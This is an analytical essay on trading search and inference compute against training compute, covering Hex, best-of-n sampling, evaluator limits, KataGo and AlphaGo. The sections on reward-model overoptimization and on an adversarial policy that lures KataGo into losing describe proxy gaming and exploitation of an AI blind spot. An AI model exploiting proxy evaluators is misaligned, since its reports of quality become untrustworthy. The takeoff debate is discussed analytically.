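His reasoning, which the newsletter Signal to Noise quotes, is mostly about cost. An accurate benchmark result can take dozens of attempts at each of hundreds of problems. A test with 100 problems and 24 attempts at each would cost $2.4 billion if it allowed $1 million of computation per attempt, and developers would have to repeat it for every new model. Time is another obstacle. Palazzolo, in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder*, reports Brown's view that models will soon be able to "work for weeks or indefinitely",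 and testing such a model could take just as long.

Brown is right that these budgets are largely unmeasured, but his argument doesn't show that larger budgets would bring large gains. Llama's accuracy after selection hardly changed between 100 samples and 10,000, and using more compute on the same method would probably have made little difference. He also says that the 85% score of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2 reflects its large inference budget. To know how much the budget contributed, we would need the same model's score with a small budget.

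A rough measurement would cost far less than billions of dollars. One attempt at each of twenty problems would cost $20 million at Brown's budget of $1 million per attempt. If the model solved about half of them, the standard error would be 11 percentage points, which is too large to rank similar models but small enough to reveal a jump from 10% to 50%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability drops rapidly, so tests that cost $1 million per attempt today may become affordable. But by then developers will have newer models that also haven't been tested at $1 million per attempt.

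## How much training compute is search worth?

Elo points, proof rates and exam scores have no common scale, so gains in one field are hard to compare with gains in another. One way to compare them is to estimate how much more training would have produced the same improvement. The most thorough experiment of this kind used the board game Hex.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the best network's rating by about 500 Elo points. This gain was the same on every board size, although adding one row and one column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

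Jones trained all the networks with searches of 64 nodes, or positions in the tree. On the 9×9 board, he varied the search during play from 1 to 512 nodes. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search compute.

Suppose agent A has had a hundredth of agent B's training. A needs 15 times as much search for each factor of ten, so it needs 15 × 15 = 225 times as much to play as well as B. If their networks are the same size and B searches 2 nodes per move, A needs about 450, which is within the range that Jones tested. If B searches 10 nodes, A needs 2,250, which is outside that range, and nobody knows whether the rule still holds there.

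In the other direction, ten times as much search was worth about seven times as much training. Together, the two rates imply about 130 Elo points per doubling of search, which happens to match Stockfish's gain per doubling of thinking time in fast games. Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily, and suggests the likely reason is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But search still uses compute at every move after training is finished.

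An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time, and Jones describes a toy model that behaves the same way. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two games in three. A player with m draws against n has an m/(m + n) chance of winning. This is an Elo lead of 400 × log₁₀(m/n), or 400 points for a tenfold advantage.

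The measured slope of 500 points is somewhat steeper than the toy model's, giving a player with ten times the compute an expected score of 95% rather than 91%. Jones suggests that agents might have a pool of strategies proportional to their compute, but says the match between the model and the measurement could be a coincidence. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength in Connect Four and Pentago also follows a power law in training compute, so at least the result for training compute isn't unique to Hex.

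### How far the trade-off stretches

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson collected trade-offs between training and inference compute for five techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their table, which gives the widest range over which each trade-off holds. Their figures are converted here from orders of magnitude to ordinary factors.

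| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Effect of larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing model size relative to training data | 16× | 5× | None |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 40× | 40× | Range vanishes near perfect play |
| Pruning (removing weights from a network) | about 10× | about 10× | Slightly wider range |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | Wider range |
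| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 10× | 28× | None |
| Chain of thought (reasoning in steps) | not available | not available | Unknown |

The value of repeated sampling depends heavily on the checker. Where a test suite or a proof assistant can check answers with little compute, drawing a million times as many samples can replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. This rate is worse than in Hex, since replacing each tenfold increase in training takes a hundredfold increase in sampling, but the trade-off holds over a far wider range than any other in the table. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expect each technique to reduce one kind of compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

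If that is right, developers should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. By using ten times as much on training and a tenth as much on inference, it could offer the same performance with 20 units instead of 101. If multiplying training compute by some factor always lets a developer divide inference compute by the same factor, total compute is lowest when it is split equally between the two. At the rate Jones measured, training would get 54%.

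A developer who expects to sample heavily should also train a smaller model on more text. The usual guideline, from DeepMind's Chinchilla work, is about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, but it leaves out the compute used to run the model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) include that compute in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. A model with 1 billion parameters can make 70 tries with the compute that a model with 70 billion parameters uses for one. With this included, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the guideline recommends. They trained such models and confirmed the advantage, though all of them had fewer than a billion parameters. The advantage is in coverage, the chance that at least one try is correct, and not in the accuracy of the answer finally selected.

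### A small model with search against a larger one

A model with M times as many parameters costs about M times as much to train on the same text and M times as much to run. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, worked out how much extra inference a small model could use for the same total. Its inference compute can grow by a factor of

M + 3(M − 1)/R,

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, divided by the number it trained on. The 3 is there because a training token takes about three times as much computation as a generated one.

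In the experiment, M was about 14. If the model will get little use (R = 0.16), the small model can use about 258 times as much compute on each answer. The factor falls to 63 at R = 0.79 and to only 16 at R = 22, because the training compute saved is then small compared with the compute needed to run the model.

Snell and colleagues tested this on 500 MATH competition problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts. The small model either searched with a process reward model or revised its own answers, using the settings that worked best at each level. The larger model answered each problem once.

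On easy and medium problems, the small model generally won when R was low. The larger model won on the hardest problems, where search made almost no progress, and with heavy use it also won on other difficult problems. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified mathematical model. In that model, extra inference beats extra training if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough.

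Several choices in the experiment favoured the small model. Snell and colleagues used the correct answers to sort the problems by difficulty, and left the compute for the 2,048 attempts out of the comparison. They also gave the larger model no search and no additional training data. These choices may somewhat exaggerate the small model's wins, but they make its failure on the hardest problems more convincing.

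### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of comparison into a general measure. It starts with the performance of a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute C and then enhanced with a technique. C′ is the estimated training compute needed to reach the same performance without the technique, and the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

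For example, Epoch AI finds that accuracy on GPQA Diamond science questions rises about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute beyond 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, a technique that added 6 points would be worth about 3.2 (√10) times as much training compute, and one that added 24 points would be worth 100 times as much.

Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results and ran no experiments themselves. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance on a relevant benchmark as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times.

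| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier picks from 100 answers | over 26 | 0.05% | 200× |
| AlphaCode's selection among its samples | about 6 | 0.45% | under 2× |
| LATS, an agent that uses tree search | over 10 | none | about 80× |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 | none | 10× |
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | over 20 | 0.1% | no increase |

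The additional training that these techniques require typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. That figure excludes the compute needed to run the model. The verifier in the first row takes little compute to train, but each answer takes 200 times as much compute to produce. This hardly matters to someone who needs answers to a few hard questions, but a company serving millions of users might do better to train a larger model.

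Many of the gains are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues often knew only that an enhanced model had beaten a larger model without the enhancement. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark is less useful than five times as much training compute, which tends to improve performance on many tasks.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the measure to newer systems. On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o was worth about a 9-fold increase in training compute. Estimates from other pairs of models and benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. Epoch AI concludes from two Claude models that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally.

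The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same data and credits most of the gain to longer thinking. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two models at equal numbers of tokens, where the newer one is only slightly ahead. Epoch AI attributes all of the newer model's gain with extended thinking off to training, but even in that mode the newer model produces two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Some of that gain is therefore probably due to extra inference, which supports Ord's reading.

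### An estimate from 2026

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) measured the exchange rate between training and inference compute across current language models, to see whether inference could undermine legal limits on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as part of a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, leading models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 inference tokens, while those trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. That ratio is almost the same as in Hex, though Ruiloba Portilla gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25.

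The agreement with Hex is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison averages over models released at different times, and better training methods could account for part of the difference. The comparison also counts tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. If model size grew with the square root of training compute, as the Chinchilla work recommends, the models with less training would be about a third the size of the others and would need only four or five times as much inference compute.

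Ord's estimates are less favourable to search. He reads Jones, together with Villalobos and Atkinson, as showing that inference compute must grow about 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in training compute. Jones's own rate gives 225-fold. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord uses a wider range, in which ten times as much inference is worth between 3 and 10 times as much pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text). The evidence fits that range but can't narrow it much.

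Reinforcement learning compute trades off against inference compute at yet another rate. From OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI replies that this estimate rests on slopes read from a handful of points, and that better algorithms can more than double the slope. The 10,000 figure is best treated as describing OpenAI's early reasoning models.

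### Straight lines and rising costs

OpenAI's charts for o1 show accuracy rising in a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord points out that such a line means compute must grow exponentially to keep accuracy rising steadily. If the score is S = a + b log₁₀ C, where C is compute, then C = 10^((S − a)/b), so each additional point multiplies the compute required by the same factor.

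By Ord's reading, o1's score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute. Suppose a score of 20% costs $1 per problem. Each further 10 points then multiplies the cost by 2.15, so 50% costs $10, 70% costs $46 and 80% costs $100. Going from 70% to 80% adds $54 per problem, which is more than the full cost of reaching 70%.

Plain repeated sampling, as in *Large Language Monkeys*, produces similar lines between about 20% and 80%, so a straight line alone doesn't show that a model uses its compute better than brute force does. Ord would be more impressed by a higher ceiling or a steeper slope. Alpha-beta pruning, for instance, halves the exponent in the compute needed to look ahead in a game, which doubles the slope.

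Ord is right about the arithmetic, but gains from training follow the same pattern. Each gain of 500 Elo points in Hex or 12 points on GPQA Diamond also requires ten times the training compute. Inference is more of a burden because users pay for it every time. That burden eases as models improve. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months.

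### What the exchange rate hides

The rate varies greatly by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, and barely any on creative writing or guessing where a photo was taken. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger inference budgets helped much more on FrontierMath than on two software engineering benchmarks.

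Extrapolating this rate far gives implausible figures. At 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute, the 2,130-point gap between AlphaGo Zero's network alone and the full program would equal about 18,000 times as much training. But the rate comes from Hex, not Go, and even in Hex it falls to zero once play is perfect. On the language benchmarks that Ruiloba Portilla studied, scores also stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every period, though newer models could usually use more tokens before levelling off.

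For some problems, search can't substitute for training compute, because the model can't solve them at any budget that anyone would pay for. This was nearly true of the hardest problems in Snell and colleagues' study. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI gives the example of models trained with reinforcement learning, which can complete long tasks from METR's tests that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference compute.

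## When does more search stop helping?

Search can also stall on problems that a model sometimes solves, because the evaluator fails to identify the correct answers. That is why Llama's accuracy after selection barely rose between 100 and 10,000 samples.

### The limit on sampling until acceptance

Suppose a system draws answers one at a time and returns the first one that its evaluator accepts. Each answer is right with probability p. The evaluator accepts right answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate f. A draw therefore produces an accepted right answer with probability pt and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the evaluator rejects the answer and the system draws again from the same starting point, so rejections don't change the balance between the two kinds of accepted answer. The share of accepted answers that are right is

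pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.01, t = 1 and f = 0.01, the accuracy is 0.01/0.0199, or about 50%. The system needs about 50 draws on average to get an acceptance, and allowing it a million draws would not change the accuracy.

The evaluator multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, here from 1 to 99 to about even. With the same evaluator, a model that is right half the time would reach 99%. Reducing f to 0.001 would bring the weak model to 91%. Rejecting some right answers does much less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a stricter threshold cut t to 0.5 and f to 0.001, accuracy would still be 83%, though the search would need about three times as many draws. With an exact checker, f is zero, so every accepted answer is right.

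This limit applies to systems that return the first accepted answer. A system that collects many accepted answers and takes a vote can do better, unless the evaluator keeps accepting the same wrong answer.

### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on short Python programming tasks. They accepted or rejected programs using the original tests of HumanEval, a standard benchmark, then used a much larger set of tests for the same tasks to determine which accepted programs were correct. In one task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded each number down passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

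Weaker models wrote more of these faulty programs. For several of these models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of tries would have let them match one GPT-4o attempt.

Wrong programs also make up a growing share of what the tests accept as attempts continue. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. About 58% of the tasks are easy for the model, which has an 87% chance of writing a correct program on each try. The other 42% are hard, and the chance is 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply the following chances that the process ends on a given attempt.

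| Attempt | Accepts a right program | Accepts a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

The first attempt finishes most of the easy tasks, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where most programs are wrong. With unlimited attempts, 72% of the tasks end with a correct program and 28% with a wrong one. More search keeps raising the number of correct programs, but from the third attempt on it adds more wrong programs than correct ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts and leave the remaining 18% of tasks unsolved.

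In the experiments, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested. With smaller penalties, some models benefited from many more attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The models are old and the tasks are short, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. Much of the problem came from the roughly half of tasks with the weakest tests, and a developer could improve those tests.

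### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-n picks the answer that an evaluator scores highest, which may be good or merely overrated. The largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of answers.

Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Answers that score 3 points above the mean are then, on average, only 1.5 points above it in true quality. More samples keep helping, but only half as much as the scores suggest. Quality falls with more search only if the evaluator's errors are worse than this among unusual answers. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the evaluator may learn to reward length, and a large search will find answers that are far too long.

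Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as n grows. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used those to choose among answers, and fitted the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

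R is the gain in true score over a single sample. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has shifted the system's answers from what the model would normally write. KL grows slowly, reaching 1.4 at 10 samples, 5.9 at 1,000 and 10 at 60,000. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's mistakes lower it. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β).

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.83 at 10 samples, peaks at 1.00 near 150, and falls to 0.95 at 1,000 and 0.66 at 60,000. Anyone who stopped at 1,000 samples might think quality had only levelled off.

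Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 samples, then tested it at up to 60,000 and found that it still fit well. They attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. β fell steadily as reward models grew, so larger ones allowed more search before results got worse. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier seen the same kind of decline when their verifier chose among more than about 400 samples.

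More training data for the evaluator also raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true scores and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the largest gain in true score each reward model could deliver. This gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exact, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%.

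In theory, the gain cannot exceed a multiple of √min(KL, log M), ignoring constants inside the logarithm, so beyond some point drawing more samples doesn't help without more comparisons. Flipping about a third of the labels at random did not change the pattern. The data barely distinguish growth in √(log M) from growth in log M for the smallest reward model, but they clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M.

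Both studies use a model in place of human judgement. Neither captures cases where people themselves prefer an answer that only looks good, so a search against human ratings could fail in ways these curves don't show.

### Can looking further ahead make play worse?

Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau proved that deeper minimax search (the kind that alpha-beta speeds up) leads to worse decisions in some games. This effect is called game-tree pathology.

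Suppose every position has two legal moves and is a win for one side or the other. The values of neighbouring positions are independent, and 62% of positions at every depth are wins for the player to move. The evaluator misjudges a random 10% of positions. A player has lost if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. A search one half-move deep recognises this only if it judges both positions correctly, which happens 81% of the time, so it misjudges 19% of lost positions. It misjudges only about 7% of won positions, because one correctly judged winning move is usually enough. Overall, its error rate is 11.7%, higher than the evaluator's own 10%, and the rate rises to 14.1% at two half-moves and 19.3% at four.

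Real games mostly avoid this pathology because neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. A player who is a queen ahead is still winning after most moves, so a single misjudged position is less likely to change the result. When Nau built a game with this kind of similarity, the pathology disappeared. Deeper searches also reach checkmates and other endings that the rules decide exactly, and evaluators tend to be more accurate in simpler positions late in the game. In Stockfish's tests, searching one half-move deeper still added 52 Elo points at depth 18.

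The calculation assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent. The averaging in Monte Carlo tree search would tend to cancel such errors, but neither averaging nor minimax can remove an error that the evaluator makes throughout a region of the game, as Stockfish did in the fortress position.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

The clearest example of a shared error comes from KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an adversary trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

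| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but search clearly helped. The extra search was very inefficient, however. Going from 4,096 simulations to 10 million improved KataGo's results against the adversary by the equivalent of about 460 Elo points. That is about 40 points per doubling of simulations, compared with about 200 for ELF OpenGo in ordinary Go. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

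The selection rule in Monte Carlo tree search helps explain why a lot of extra search can make little difference. With the constant c at 1, if the policy gives an untried move a probability of 0.0001, it takes a million simulations at that position for the move's exploration bonus, U, to reach 0.1. If the evaluator rates the favourite 0.1 higher than the untried move, the search will hardly try that move before then. KataGo's policy and evaluator are parts of one network that learned from the same games, so where the evaluator misses a threat, the policy is likely to give the defence a low probability.

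KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a new network running only 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations and 17.5% at 100,000.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two more defences. One defence alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table also includes a figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

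| Defended program | Attacker wins, less search | Attacker wins, more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | not reported | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, new attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Nine rounds, final attacker from those rounds | not reported | 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% at 65,536 |

Giving the nine-round defender more search almost completely stopped one attack, but another still won 42% of games when the defender had 16 times as much search. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggests that some attacks delay the collapse until it is further ahead than the network can predict. That would explain why searching somewhat deeper sometimes fixes the problem, though nobody has tested the idea on these games.

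The defences did make attacks require more computation. But the programs didn't learn a general rule about rings from training against known attacks, though human beginners can learn one easily. The transformer's failure suggests that the original network design wasn't the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

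Search corrects an evaluator's mistake only when it reaches positions or answers that reveal the mistake. If the policy doesn't suggest them, or the evaluator misjudges them in the same way, more search mostly confirms the original judgement. A system's average strength doesn't show whether search will correct its mistakes. KataGo's search failed to correct some even though KataGo was far stronger than any human in ordinary games.

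### Repeated mistakes and missing steps

A large set of samples can also be less varied than it looks. Suppose a model chooses a sound approach to a problem 5% of the time, and then solves it 40% of the time. Each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, so 100 of them have an 87% chance of at least one success. If the system instead chooses one approach and uses it for all 100 attempts, the chance is only 5%, because they all depend on that one choice. The same problem can arise when a search extends a few promising openings, or when agents read one another's notes, if an early mistake looks convincing.

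Fresh sampling makes attempts independent, but it can't produce a solution that is beyond the model's ability. Stroebl and colleagues drew 1,000 programs for each HumanEval task from Command Light, a weak model from Cohere. For a substantial share of the tasks, no program passed even the original tests, so a better checker would not have helped.

When a solution has many steps, checking each one can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If a proof needs ten particular steps and the model proposes each with a probability of 1%, it will write the whole proof correctly about once in 10^20 attempts. If a checker could confirm each correct step before the model went on, about 1,000 proposals would be enough. Lean gives only part of this help, because it can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads to a proof. If the model never proposes one of the ten steps, neither method will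 find the proof.

### Where search should pay

Search first requires some chance of success. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, a search needs around 1/p attempts, or far fewer if it can check partial progress. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for training. A method using a verifier can outperform any method that only imitates expert solutions if the model's attempts vary in quality and it has a reasonable chance of producing better-than-average ones. The advantage grows with the square root of the token budget. The Llama models they examined met both conditions on mathematics problems.

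The evaluator must also become stricter as problems get harder. Accepted answers are mostly right only if pt is greater than (1 − p)f. On a hard problem p is small, so f must be less than about pt. When one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the evaluator can accept almost 1% of bad answers before they outnumber the good ones it accepts. When one in a million succeeds, it can accept only about one bad answer in a million. Few learned evaluators are likely to be that reliable, but a proof assistant can be. This is why a search of thousands or millions of attempts is much more likely to help in formal mathematics than with open-ended questions.

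With a learned evaluator, a moderate amount of search is usually safer, especially if wrong answers would have serious consequences or the search may reach answers unlike those in the evaluator's training data. Developers can find where more search stops helping by independently checking the answers returned at several amounts of search. They can't rely on the evaluator's own scores for this, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments those scores kept rising after true quality had started to fall.

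## Were the gains sudden, and is the pattern real?

Whether a gain counts as sudden depends on how fast progress was before it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to help forecast AI, therefore measures jumps in years:

size of jump = (value reached − value the earlier trend predicted) / earlier gain per year.

If the best program in a game usually gains 50 Elo points a year and a new one appears 300 points above the trend, the discontinuity is six years. The group mainly looks for jumps of ten years or more.

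*Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, found no large sudden gains in chess. It tracks the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, using ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The most notable jump came in 2008 and was equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate. That year the association began testing some programs on a much faster computer, just as a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. The average program gained 120 points at the time, and the jump on this list was larger by roughly the same amount than the jump on lists whose hardware had not changed. This suggests that faster computers account for a good part of the 2008 jump.

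The data end two years before Stockfish adopted its neural network, but the resulting gain equaled only about two years of earlier progress, far short of the threshold. The list also omits AlphaZero because it covers only programs that the association could run, and DeepMind never released AlphaZero.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play in 2017. But near the end of that period, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015 was about 1,200 Elo points stronger than Crazy Stone, the best commercial program. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called it a "large, sudden jump in strength".

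An expert quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go?* (2016) described AlphaGo as the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search. This slightly overstates its novelty, since Tesauro and Galperin had combined a much smaller neural network with a Monte Carlo search in 1996. Developers were also adding neural networks to the searches of two other Go programs in the months before AlphaGo's announcement. One of these programs, from Facebook, had climbed two to three amateur ranks in that time.

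Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in early 2016 that hardware and effort explained much of the jump. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors, far more than any earlier Go program had reported using. Changing only the hardware raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two working on its Go program. Brundage thought it misleading to compare a small team's program on a small computer with a large team's program on a cluster, and proposed tracking the best results separately for each level of resources.

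How much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware depends on which version is the baseline. On a single machine with eight graphics processors, it already led Crazy Stone by about 960 Elo points, so the cluster added only a fifth of the total lead. With one graphics processor, the lead shrinks to about 250 points. Nobody ran the older programs on comparable hardware, which would settle the question.

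Earlier forecasts also varied. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was about a year off. A year before the announcement, Michael Bowling, who had built a near-perfect program for a simpler form of poker, predicted it would take at most five years. Rémi Coulom, Crazy Stone's author, had expected about ten. Progress on the main online ranking had slowed in the years before AlphaGo, so a forecaster who fitted only those years would have measured a much larger jump than one who used Yamashita's trend. Brundage guessed that AlphaGo arrived perhaps a few years early. That seems about right, and it makes AlphaGo a real break in the trend, though probably one of less than ten years.

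### The debate over takeoff

AlphaGo became a test case in an argument about "takeoff", the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks that this could happen abruptly. His argument, which Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes, runs roughly as follows:

1. AlphaGo added only a small amount of innovation to earlier AI technology.
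2. It nevertheless broke the trend in Go performance.
3. So a system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs may have much less than 95% of the ability, and the twentieth can produce a leap.

Yudkowsky grants that AlphaGo had many technical precursors, but says that "they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". He is right about the technical precursors, and also about the graph if a break of a few years counts as a lack of smoothness. His critics dispute the inference from Go to AI in general.

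The economist Robin Hanson argues that a leap in Go is little evidence about takeoff, because Go is a narrow task that a single technique can transform. He compares general ability to the strength of a city or a country, which depends on doing many different things well, and he argues that no single technique improves all of them at once. Later results count partly against him, because DeepMind extended its method from Go to chess, shogi and then formal proof while keeping its main parts. But each extension required new training and a domain with exact rules, and DeepSeek abandoned tree search after trying it on ordinary reasoning.

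Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects gradual progress for a different reason. When an ability is valuable, many well-funded groups compete to build it, so somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first. Few people were working on Go and there was little money in it, so one rich company could leap ahead. On this view, AlphaGo shows what happens in neglected fields, and advanced AI will not be a neglected field. A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that crowded fields also overlook good ideas.

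Issawiki raises the question of how many designs DeepMind tried and how good the second best was. If DeepMind built a long series of improving versions, the leap looked sudden partly because outsiders saw only one of them. DeepMind has not published such a history. The four versions it later named, from the one that beat Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero, gained about 2,000 Elo points in two years. At that pace, AlphaGo's initial lead over Crazy Stone would have taken a little more than a year to build.

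### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Reasoning models are a better test of Christiano's argument than Go was, because by 2024 language models were attracting enormous investment. Epoch AI has looked for a break in the trend three times, mainly with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

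Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The lines meet at 8 April 2024, when the rate rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Two lines fit better than one in 80–90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion, but Epoch AI did not compare them with a smooth exponential curve.

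OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, after that whole interval had ended. This timing doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause of the acceleration, because a fit with two connected lines can't show a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September and then rose faster, the best-fitting bend would fall some months earlier, where the two lines would meet.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, including separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, by how well each predicted later results it had not been fitted to. Progress had clearly accelerated on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. Separate lines did best overall, and they showed a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual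 measures.

Epoch AI's September 2026 update estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the two fitted lines were about 4.7 points apart, or nine months of progress at the earlier rate. The lines meet in February 2024 if extended backwards, so a sudden jump that September could alone explain why a fit that requires the lines to connect puts the bend in spring.

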